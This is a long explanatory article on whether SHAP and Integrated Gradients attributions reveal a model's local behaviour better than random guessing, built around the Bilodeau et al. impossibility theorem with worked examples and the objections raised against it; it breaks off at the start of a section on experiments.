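# Whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients beat random baselines, and what faithful explanation requires

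## What SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. A model takes in a list of features (a patient's blood values, the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence) and returns a number, such as the probability of a disease. The attribution method gives each feature a score meant to express its contribution to that prediction.

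*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients. These are two of the best-known methods, and many practitioners trust them more than simpler ones because they come with mathematical guarantees. The guarantees don't establish whether a user learns more about a model from the scores than from a random guess, and researchers have since studied that question with both proofs and experiments.

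### A use with consequences

Clinical trials admit only patients who meet certain medical criteria, such as thresholds on blood tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021) reports that eight in ten patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer did not qualify for drug trials. The article describes a study that Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues published in *Nature* that year. The team built Trial Pathfinder, a program that emulates past trials on health records under different sets of criteria. For each resulting group of patients, it computes the hazard ratio, which compares the death rate under the treatment with the death rate under the alternative.

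To find out what each criterion contributed, the team computed its Shapley value. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes this as the average change in the hazard ratio from adding the criterion, over all combinations of the others. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes the team's conclusion that criteria with Shapley values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival".

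The team used the records of 61,094 patients to propose looser criteria that could double the number of eligible patients. They had more than the scores to support the proposal, because the emulation also yields a result for the relaxed criteria as a set. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that relaxing them lowered the relative risk for overall survival by 0.05. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a review from 2026, still cites Trial Pathfinder as a way to relax criteria without sacrificing safety. But people infer "no effect" from a score near zero with all kinds of models, usually without a second calculation to check it.

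### SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. In SHAP the features are the players. Imagine that they join the game one at a time, in random order, and that the model's output changes with each arrival. SHAP credits each change to the feature that has just joined and averages the credit over all possible orders. For feature $j$ out of $p$ features:

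$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a set of features already added, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $j$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's output given only the features in $S$.

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so computing $v(S)$ requires filling them in, and there are two main ways to do this. Marginal SHAP keeps the known features at their current values and draws the others from a reference distribution $\mu$, often the training data, without regard to the known values: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known values: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$.

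The model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2\,x_2$ outputs 1 at the input $(1,1)$ and 0 at $(0,0)$, which serves as the single point of comparison. SHAP switches the features from 0 to 1 one at a time and averages each feature's contribution over both orders. If $x_1$ is switched first, the output stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still 0. Switching $x_2$ then raises the output to 1, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the other order $x_1$ gets all of it, so the average is 1/2 for each feature. The square on $x_1$ doesn't affect these values, because SHAP evaluates the model only where each feature is 0 or 1.

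Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent. Suppose a model returns $x_1$, and in the data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, with both averaging zero. At the input $(1,1)$, marginal SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Conditional SHAP gives each of them 1/2, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, even though the model never uses $x_2$.

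Whether that is a defect depends on what the user wants to know. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the marginal version suits questions about the model, the conditional version suits questions about the data, and neither is right in general. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) says nobody should use conditional averaging on correlated features, because it turns a correlation into an effect that does not exist. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that conditional scores are highly sensitive to sparse data. *InstaSHAP* (2025), however, uses only the conditional version, arguing that marginal scores overemphasise the model's algebra and neglect the statistics of the data.

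Researchers disagree on which version of SHAP is the normal one. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumed independent features to make the computation feasible, which gives the marginal version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while Bilodeau and colleagues describe the marginal one as the most common implementation. They prove their results for marginal SHAP and leave conditional SHAP to future work.

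### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of a model is the list of its slopes, one per feature. Each slope measures how fast the output changes as that feature moves slightly from its current value. Using these slopes as attribution scores is the obvious first approach, and Sundararajan and colleagues started from a flaw in it. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero, even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

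Integrated Gradients avoids this by collecting slopes along the way. It draws a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, averages the slope for each feature along that line, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5% of the true value. Integrated Gradients needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network, whereas the general form of SHAP needs only the model's outputs.

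For $x_1^2x_2$, the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ consists of the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The slope for $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$, which equals $2\alpha^2$ on the line and averages 2/3. The slope for $x_2$ is $x_1^2$, which equals $\alpha^2$ on the line and averages 1/3. So Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ twice the credit of $x_2$, while SHAP gives them equal shares.

With a single reference input, SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagree because they follow different paths from the reference input to the actual one. Both divide the resulting change in output among the features. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line, changing all features together. SHAP switches features one at a time from their reference values to their actual values and averages over every order. Sundararajan and colleagues give the starker example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, with reference input $(0,0)$. Integrated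 Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, which sets the minimum, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

The choice of reference input matters just as much. If the reference in the running example is $(0,1)$ instead of $(0,0)$, $x_2$ is the same in the reference and the input, so both methods give $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, even though the model, input and prediction have not changed. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a near-zero output and no signal of its own, such as an all-black image, but concede that an image of pure noise would also qualify.

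### Completeness and linearity

SHAP and Integrated Gradients share two properties on which the later impossibility proof depends. The first is completeness: the scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction on the reference input or distribution,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

In the running example the right-hand side is $1-0=1$, and both 1/2 + 1/2 and 2/3 + 1/3 meet it. (For Integrated Gradients the model must be smooth enough. Sundararajan and colleagues stated the condition too loosely, as Bilodeau and colleagues note, but a continuously differentiable model always qualifies.)

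Bilodeau and colleagues use "linearity" to mean that if a model has no interactions, so that it is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then the score of feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$ and the feature's own value and reference values. Sundararajan and colleagues use the word for a broader requirement, that the scores for any weighted sum of two models must equal the same weighted sum of the two models' scores.

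For a model without interactions, completeness and linearity together determine the score of feature $j$: it is $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the reference values. Every complete and linear method therefore gives the same scores for such a model. For $x_1^2+3x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with reference input $(0,0)$, the scores are 1 and 3. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree only when features interact. In $x_1^2x_2$, for example, the features multiply, so completeness fixes the total but linearity doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

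Requiring further properties removes that freedom, but researchers have chosen different ones. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three requirements: the scores account for the whole output, missing features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because the second covers only single paths and SHAP averages over many.

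Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because every experimental test they could think of failed to separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input. If someone alters the highlighted pixels and the output drops, the model may only be reacting to a kind of image absent from its training data. The axioms avoid this problem, and one of them, completeness, guarantees that the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the reference input. But they don't establish what a user may conclude from any single score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Each score is a share of the difference in output, which may not be the quantity the user wanted.

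### Methods without a fixed total

Experiments also test several other methods, none of which has to satisfy completeness. The plain gradient, which is 2 and 1 in the running example, measures rates of change, not shares of an output. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients to even out erratic slopes. LIME samples inputs near the one in question, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, can produce scores that do not add up to the prediction. Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a neutral value and records how far the output falls.

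The table gives the scores of all six methods for $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and occlusion use the reference input $(0,0)$. SmoothGrad and LIME use the settings from Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. Both use Gaussian noise with variance 0.1, and LIME fits a linear model with no constant term and a penalty of weight 1 on large coefficients.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
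|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| LIME | about 0.45 | about 0.36 | about 0.81 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All of these rows are correct. The occlusion scores sum to 2 because removing either feature makes the product zero, so each feature gets full credit for it.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

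Papers on attribution use "baseline" for two unrelated things. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the reference input where the path starts, such as a black image or a row of zeros. Claims that Integrated Gradients "depends on the baseline" refer to this input. Experimental papers often use the word for a random control, which is a ranking or map produced without looking at the model that a useful method should outperform. Claims that Integrated Gradients "fails to beat the baseline" refer to this control. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "random baseline" differently, for randomly drawn values that fill in for missing features when computing SHAP.

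### What users read into the scores

People seldom want a share of a difference for its own sake. They want to know something about the model, and they tend to draw one of three inferences:

1. A positive score means that raising the feature would raise the output. Lundberg and Lee come close to this in a figure on handwritten digits, where the caption explains that red areas increase the probability of a class.
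2. A zero score means that the feature does not matter. This is the reading in the lung cancer study.
3. The top-ranked features are the ones the prediction rests on. Sundararajan and colleagues offer attribution as a way to learn which pixels "were responsible for a certain label being picked", and they suggest that retina specialists could use it to decide borderline cases of diabetic eye disease.

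The inferences from positive and zero scores are claims about local behaviour, meaning how the output responds when one feature moves a given distance from its present value. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that both inferences can fail for any complete and linear method. The inference from a ranking is usually a claim about removal, which researchers test by deleting the top features and measuring the effect.

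An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes what the model does, and plausible to the degree that it matches what people expect.

Early evidence for SHAP included a test of the second kind. Lundberg and Lee told volunteers about a sickness score that is 2 when a patient has both fever and cough, 5 with only one of the two, and 0 otherwise, and asked them to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms. Their answers, here and in a similar task about prize money, agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an older method for neural networks that also uses a reference input. The volunteers knew the whole rule, so their judgement was some evidence that an attribution was correct. Nobody knows the rule a neural network follows, so an attribution map that looks sensible may only match what the viewer already believed.

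## The proof that attributions can be no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues posted their impossibility theorem in December 2022 and published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. The theorem covers every complete and linear attribution method, including marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It concerns questions about a model's local behaviour, such as whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases a little. If a user knows only the model's attribution scores and that it belongs to a moderately rich class, such as the common kinds of neural network, no way of reading the scores guarantees better answers to these questions than tossing a coin.

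### Reading a score as a test

People usually read an attribution to decide between two descriptions of a model. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk of default. An engineer wants to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues use both examples and argue that "understanding" a model is not well defined until someone names such a concrete task.

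The proof treats reading an attribution as a statistical hypothesis test, with two competing descriptions of the model as the null and alternative hypotheses. A test is any rule that takes the attribution scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. "Assume the output rises with the feature if the score is positive" is such a rule. Others might apply a threshold, compare ranks, or feed the scores into a second neural network trained to interpret them. The theorem covers all such rules, so a cleverer way of reading the scores can't get around it.

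Two rates measure how good a test is. Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Write $\mathcal F_0$ for the models in the class that fit the null hypothesis, $\mathcal F_1$ for those that fit the alternative, $\Phi(f)$ for the scores of model $f$, and $h$ for the test. Then

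$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\Phi(f)).$$

The symbol "inf" stands for the lowest value over the set. Specificity and sensitivity here are worst cases over models, whereas doctors usually quote them as averages over patients. A user has one trained network and doesn't know which model in the class it is, so a guarantee has to hold for all of them. Averaging over models would require knowing how often each kind occurs in practice.

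Now suppose the user ignores the scores and tosses a biased coin, rejecting the null hypothesis with probability $q$. The coin has no connection to the model, so the probability of rejection is $q$ whether the null hypothesis is true or false. The sensitivity is therefore $q$ and the specificity is $1-q$, which sum to one for every choice of $q$. For example, always rejecting ($q=1$) gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. A test beats random guessing only if its sensitivity and specificity sum to more than one, and a perfect test has a sum of two.

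### Four models with one feature

Take a model with a single feature, whose present value is 1, and let the reference input be 0. The user wants to know how the output behaves while the feature stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Here are four models that differ in this respect or in their output at the reference input:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Slope from 0.8 to 1.2 | Score |
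|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | +1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dipping | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | +1 | 0 |

The rising model is a straight line. Each of the others consists of two straight pieces that meet at 0.8 and keep their slopes beyond the values in the table.

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the whole difference in output, $f(1)-f(0)$, so the rising, falling and flat models all get a score of 1. Integrated Gradients gets this score by averaging the slope along the path. For the falling model, the slope is 1.5 over the first 0.8 of the path and −1 over the last 0.2, which gives $1.5\times0.8-1\times0.2=1$. The falling stretch contributes only −0.2, so the earlier rise outweighs it.

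The dipping model has the same outputs as the rising model between 0.8 and 1.2, but its score is 0 because it also outputs 1 at the reference input. So a model's score and its behavior near the input do not determine each other.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the output rises with the feature between 0.8 and 1.2, and the alternative is that it falls. Let $q$ be the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when the score is 1. For the rising model, the test is right with probability $1-q$, so its specificity is at most $1-q$. For the falling model, it is right with probability $q$, so its sensitivity is at most $q$. The sum of specificity and sensitivity is therefore at most one. This bound holds for any threshold or more elaborate rule, because changing the rule changes only the value of $q$.

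A definite rule can do worse than a coin flip. The common rule that a positive score means the output rises is wrong for the falling model every time, so its sensitivity is zero. Another model outputs 3 at the reference input, falls to 0.8 at input 0.8, and then rises with slope +1, reaching 1 at input 1. Its score is $1-3=-2$, so the rule is wrong again and has zero specificity too.

Knowing the prediction doesn't help, because all four models output 1 at the actual input. Repeating the calculation with other reference inputs doesn't necessarily help either. With reference inputs of 0, 0.5 and 2, the rising model gets scores of 1, 0.5 and −1. A falling model gets the same three scores if its graph runs through (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), rises to (0.8, 1.2), falls to (1.2, 0.8), and rises again to (2, 2). The same construction works for any finite number of reference inputs outside the neighbourhood,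 though the model may need more bends and steeper slopes.

### From one feature to many

Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Suppose a credit model adds up ten functions of one feature each, one of which is the rising model. If the falling model replaces it, the scores of the other nine features stay the same by linearity, and the tenth stays at 1 by completeness. The two credit models therefore have identical lists of ten scores, so a test that uses the whole list cannot distinguish them any better than one that uses a single score.

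Few neural networks are sums of one-feature functions, but the bound still holds for a class of networks that includes such sums. This is because specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over the class, and adding models to a class cannot raise its worst case.

For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a similar construction works on any network, including one with interactions. Both methods are linear in the broader sense that Sundararajan and colleagues use, so the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Take this function of the feature in question:

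$$k(x)=-\tfrac14x+\tfrac54\max(0,\,x-0.8)$$

The function $k$ depends on one feature. It equals 0 at both the reference input 0 and the actual input 1, so every feature's score for $k$ is zero, but its slope is +1 between 0.8 and 1.2. Adding $s$ times $k$ to a network therefore doesn't change the prediction at the actual input or any of the SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores. It does change the network's slope for that feature by $s$ everywhere between 0.8 and 1.2.

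The models in the table follow this construction. The falling model is the rising model minus $2k$, the flat model is the rising model minus $k$, and the dipping model is the constant 1 plus $k$. Since $s$ can be any number, each network has counterparts with the same scores and an arbitrarily steep local slope in either direction.

### The two assumptions

The argument works only if part of the reference distribution lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the reference input in the example were 0.9 instead of 0, the scores would be 0.1 for the rising model, −0.1 for the falling model and 0 for the flat one. Each score would be the effect of a small local change, so its sign would give the right answer.

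The rising and falling models can get the same score even if only part of the reference distribution's weight lies outside the region around the input. Suppose half the weight is on 0 and half on 0.9. The rising model then gets a score of $1-(0+0.9)/2=0.55$, and the falling model gets the same score if its output at 0 is −0.2 instead of 0. As the outside weight shrinks, the falling model's outputs there must become more extreme. With only 1% of the weight on 0 and the rest on 0.9, its output at 0 would have to be −19.8. A class of models whose outputs must stay between 0 and 1 contains no such model, so a reference distribution concentrated tightly around the input could be informative for that class.

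An on/off feature can also fall outside the theorem. If the feature is on and its reference value is "off", the only possible change is to switch it off, to its reference value. The eligibility criteria in the lung cancer study are of this kind. Such a feature can still affect the output when its Shapley value is zero, because interactions between features can make its effects cancel in the average. Suppose a model outputs 0 with both of two features off, −1 with only the first on, 0 with only the second on, and 1 with both on. The first feature lowers the output by 1 if it is switched on first and raises it by 1 if it is switched on second, so its Shapley value is zero. But with both features on, switching off the first reduces the output from 1 to 0.

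The other assumption concerns the model class. It has to contain models that behave in a given way inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it in straight pieces, as the models in the table do. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that ReLU networks meet this condition. These are neural networks whose units compute $\max(0,z)$, and they are among the most widely used. A network with one hidden layer of three units is enough for the falling model:

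$$f(x)=1.5\max(0,x)-1.5\max(0,-x)-2.5\max(0,\,x-0.8).$$

One hidden layer also suffices for any sum of such one-feature functions. Piecewise-linear functions with interactions can require more. An early guarantee used more hidden layers as the number of features grew, with ten for 1,000 features. In *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) prove that two hidden layers are always enough to represent any continuous piecewise-linear function exactly. Networks with at least two hidden layers are therefore deep enough to satisfy the assumption. However, the result doesn't limit how many units each layer may need, and it concerns what a network can represent, not what training will produce.

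The proof does not apply to some simpler classes of models. In a linear regression the slope is the same everywhere, so dividing a feature's score by the difference between its value and the reference value gives the slope exactly. Restricting the class to models that never decrease excludes the falling model, so raising a feature cannot do harm. But the class still contains the rising and flat models, which both give a score of 1, so the scores alone cannot establish whether the feature has any local effect.

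### The theorem

Under these two assumptions, Theorem 3.3 of Bilodeau and colleagues gives the following bound for every complete and linear attribution method and every test that uses only its scores:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)+\mathrm{Sens}(h)\le1.$$

The general proof works like the example, but we can choose any local behaviour for a feature and any score. In a model without interactions, each feature has its own function, and its score is that function's value at the input minus the function's average over the reference distribution. Part of that distribution lies outside the neighbourhood, where the chosen local behaviour does not constrain the function. We can raise or lower the function there to shift the average until the feature gets the chosen score.

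One can therefore build two models with the same scores, one satisfying the null hypothesis and the other satisfying the alternative. A test based on those scores rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability for both models, and the bound follows as before.

Preferring simple models doesn't make the scores more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues note that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple one it gets wrong. The falling and flat models illustrate this, since each has a single bend at the same place.

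The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. These properties are compatible, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Sarpong and Commey mistakenly summarise the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Should a feature go up or down?

Researchers use "recourse" for advice to people on how to change a model's decision about them. To give such advice, one has to know the direction in which each feature should move. For feature $j$ and a distance $\delta$, the two hypotheses are:

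- **Null:** the output increases with $x_j$ throughout the range from $x_j-\delta$ to $x_j+\delta$.
- **Alternative:** the output decreases with $x_j$ throughout that range.

The rising and falling models fit these descriptions with $\delta=0.2$ and have the same score. The theorem therefore applies, so no complete and linear method can guarantee better advice than a coin toss.

The falling model has a shape that could easily occur in practice. Suppose the feature is the dose of a drug and the output is a patient's predicted recovery. The prediction is 0 with no drug, rises to 1.2 at a dose of 0.8, and then falls as side effects set in. For a patient on a dose of 1, the drug gets a score of 1, which correctly measures how much higher the prediction is than it would be with no drug. A doctor who took the positive score as a reason to increase the dose to 1.2 would lower the predicted recovery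 from 1 to 0.8.

Choosing the highest-ranked feature doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the model adds a second treatment, with a score of only 0.1, whose effect rises steadily with its dose. The drug ranks first by a wide margin, but raising its dose would lower the predicted recovery, while raising the second treatment's dose would improve it.

### Does the output depend on a watermark?

A spurious feature is one that a model relies on although it has no proper bearing on the task, such as a watermark that happens to appear on most training photographs of one class. To detect it, a user needs to know whether the output depends on the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a test with a distance $\delta$ and a minimum effect $\varepsilon$:

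- **Null:** the output stays constant when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ and the other features stay put.
- **Alternative:** some such move changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$.

The proof needs only two local behaviours. The output is a horizontal line under the null hypothesis and a line with slope $\varepsilon/\delta$ under the alternative, where it has changed by $\varepsilon$ at the edge of the neighbourhood. With $\delta=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the slope is 1, and these are the flat and rising models. Both again have a score of 1.

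A score of zero doesn't reliably mean "no effect" either. The feature correctly scores 0 in a model that outputs 1 everywhere, but it also scores 0 in the model $1+10k$, because that model outputs 1 at both the reference input and the actual input. The slope of $1+10k$ near the actual input is 10, so moving the feature from 1 to 1.2 raises the output from 1 to 3. A larger multiple of $k$ produces a larger effect with the same score, so such cases exist for any minimum effect $\varepsilon$.

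The flat model does depend on its feature in one sense: its output would fall from 1 to 0 if the feature dropped to its reference value. The score of 1 correctly measures this change. More generally, for a model without interactions, a complete and linear score with a single reference input equals the change in output when the feature moves from its reference value to its present value. If the user wants to know that change, the theorem is no objection to using the score.

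The reference input is often a poor match for the question. An engineer worried about a watermark wants to compare the photograph with a copy that shows ordinary background in place of the mark. With the usual all-black reference, the attribution method compares the marked pixels with black ones. Another user may want to know what happens if the mark becomes slightly fainter, which is a local question of the kind the theorem covers.

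### Why the gradient escapes

At the input 1, the plain gradient is +1 for the rising model, −1 for the falling model, 0 for the flat model and +1 for the dipping model. All four values correctly describe the behaviour between 0.8 and 1.2. The gradient is linear in the theorem's sense, but it isn't complete. It doesn't have to account for the difference between the prediction and the output at a distant reference input, so the model's behaviour out there can't affect it.

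Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient succeeds for sufficiently small changes (Proposition 3.5), but that complete and linear methods fail even then (Proposition 3.6). In the example, the neighbourhood can shrink to the range from 0.99 to 1.01, with a new falling model that runs from (0, 0) to (0.99, 1.01), falls to (1.01, 0.99), and then rises again with slope +1. For every positive input, its output is within 0.02 of the rising model's, so no ordinary comparison of accuracy would separate them. Both models still have a score of 1, but the gradient at 1 is +1 for the rising model and −1 for the falling one.

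How small a change has to be depends on the model. The proof of Proposition 3.5 fixes the model first and then picks a distance short enough for it, because no single distance works for a whole rich class. For example, a model could have slope +1 between 0.99 and 1.01, slope −1 everywhere else, and an output of 1 at the input 1. The gradient there is +1, and raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output, but raising it by 0.2 lowers the output to 0.82.

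The gradient is exact for models that are linear throughout the neighbourhood, as all four in the table are. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so almost every input has some region around it where this holds, but the region may be much smaller than any change a user has in mind. For example, a guarantee that covers a one-cent increase in income is of little use to a loan applicant considering a 10% increase.

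Incomplete methods can also fail in the way the theorem describes. Occlusion, for example, is not complete when features interact. But the proof uses only models without interactions, where occlusion gives the same scores as complete methods, so the same bound applies. On the four models in the table, occlusion with a neutral value of 0 gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do.

SmoothGrad can fail too, although it averages slopes around the input instead of using a reference input. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.1, more than half of the noisy copies in the example fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. A model with slope −1 inside that range and about 2.8 outside it therefore gets a SmoothGrad score of 1, the same score as the rising model.

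## Whether the proof holds for trained networks

The objections to the theorem concern its premises, not its mathematics. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the user asks about the model's local behaviour, that a method of interpreting the scores must work for every model in the class, and that the user has the scores for only one input. Someone could reject any of these assumptions, or accept them all and still doubt that training ever produces networks like the ones in the proof.

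### A contrast instead of a change

In the third edition of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (March 2025), Christoph Molnar accepts the theorem's conclusion but doesn't consider it a flaw in SHAP. His chapter *Shapley Values* cites Bilodeau and colleagues and warns that a positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction. He thinks the score explains why the prediction differs from the average prediction on the reference data. In his example, a model prices an apartment at €300,000, which is €10,000 below the average. A ban on cats contributes −€50,000, a nearby park €30,000, the floor area €10,000 and the storey nothing. These numbers show a buyer why the price is below average, but not how much another five square metres would add to it.

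Sometimes a user needs the contrast with a reference input. Sarpong and Commey give the model $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. At the input 1, with reference input 0, the output has risen by 0.993, and Integrated Gradients attributes all of that rise to the feature. The gradient at 1 is about 0.034, so someone using it to explain the high output would conclude that the feature hardly matters. But the gradient is the useful number for someone deciding whether to raise the feature further, because moving from 1 to 1.2 adds only 0.004.

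A contrast also changes with the reference data. Molnar takes a male Adélie penguin that a model gives a 21% probability of being female, against an average of 51%. When he compares it with all the penguins in the data, bill length makes the largest contribution towards "female", and most features contribute towards "male". When he compares it only with other Adélies, body weight accounts for the low probability. Neither answer is a mistake, and Sarpong and Commey likewise argue that changing the reference input changes the question being answered. They consider this dependence a fault only if researchers hide their choice or present the result as the one correct attribution.

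The defence works best for models without interactions, where each score is a before-and-after comparison for one feature. With interactions, only the total of the scores is such a comparison, and a single feature's share is an average over artificial mixtures of the actual input and reference examples. Molnar calls these mixtures "Frankenstein's Monsters" and warns that the score is not the change in prediction from removing the feature from the model. So the contrast view defines the scores precisely, but it's harder to say what a user should do with a single score.

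*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) argues that in many applications the core question is how to change the inputs to get a desired outcome. It therefore compares the current input with one that gives the desired outcome, cuts the move between them into small steps, and divides the change in output among the steps. This avoids using a distant and irrelevant reference input. However, someone must already have found an input that gives the desired outcome. Running the model on that input establishes that the change works, and the attribution only divides up the resulting change in output.

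Molnar defends SHAP, but he says that Shapley values cannot support a statement such as how many points a credit score would gain from an extra €300 of income. He therefore agrees with the theorem's conclusion on the loan applicant's question. The remaining disagreement is over whether to blame the method or the people who interpret it that way.

### How often a test has to be right

The theorem measures specificity and sensitivity by the worst case, so a single model in the class can ruin a test, even if nobody ever trains such a model. In his newsletter post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar objects to this style of argument in general. He once got an electric shock from poking a toaster's heating element with a spoon, but he still thinks toasters are worth having. By the same reasoning, a scenario in which an explanation method does harm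 does not prove that people should stop using it. He admits that the net benefit is also hard to show, because that would take a representative sample of real applications and a way to measure success.

Worst cases matter most when someone has a reason to produce them. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, gives the example of a company that has refused someone a loan. The company has little reason to reveal what drove the decision, since the applicant could then make the smallest change that reverses it. The company also controls the model, so it could add a suitably scaled version of the function $k$ from the previous section. This would change how the prediction responds to the applicant's income without changing any of the applicant's SHAP scores. The applicant therefore needs a guarantee, while a developer debugging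 her own model has no such opponent and may be content with a method that is usually right.

Bilodeau and colleagues have one result about averages, Proposition 3.10. It concerns models with one feature of the form $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $a$ is random, and the common rule that a positive score means that the output rises with the feature. They show that the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. (The proof tacitly assumes that the reference values average zero.)

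A simplified version is easy to check by hand. Let the input be 1 and the reference input 0. The score is then $f(1)-f(0)=a-1$, while the slope at the input is $na-1$. Whenever $a$ lies between $1/n$ and 1, the score is negative although the output is rising. With $n=2$ and $a=0.75$, for example, the score is −0.25 and the slope is +0.5. If $a$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the probability of a wrong sign is

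$$\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1n\right),$$

which is 25% for $n=2$ and 45% for $n=10$, and approaches the 50% of a coin toss as $n$ grows. These are smooth curves that turn at most once between the reference input and the actual one, so the errors don't depend on the sharp bends of the four models in the previous section.

The proposition covers much less than the theorem because it concerns only the rule that reads the sign. Since $a$ is the only unknown in this family, a user who knew the family could work out $a$ from the score and get the slope right every time. The theorem rules out such inference for rich classes, but only in the worst case. An average over random polynomials also differs from an average over the networks that people train, so evidence about those networks has to come from experiments.

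### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues concede that training may give networks enough structure to make attributions informative in practice. To test this, they used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, trained ten neural networks on each, and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They compared each attribution score with a threshold to infer the network's local behaviour, and repeated this for 40 thresholds. Each threshold gives a pair of specificity and sensitivity, and the pairs trace a curve. Random guessing gives a straight line on which the two rates sum to one.

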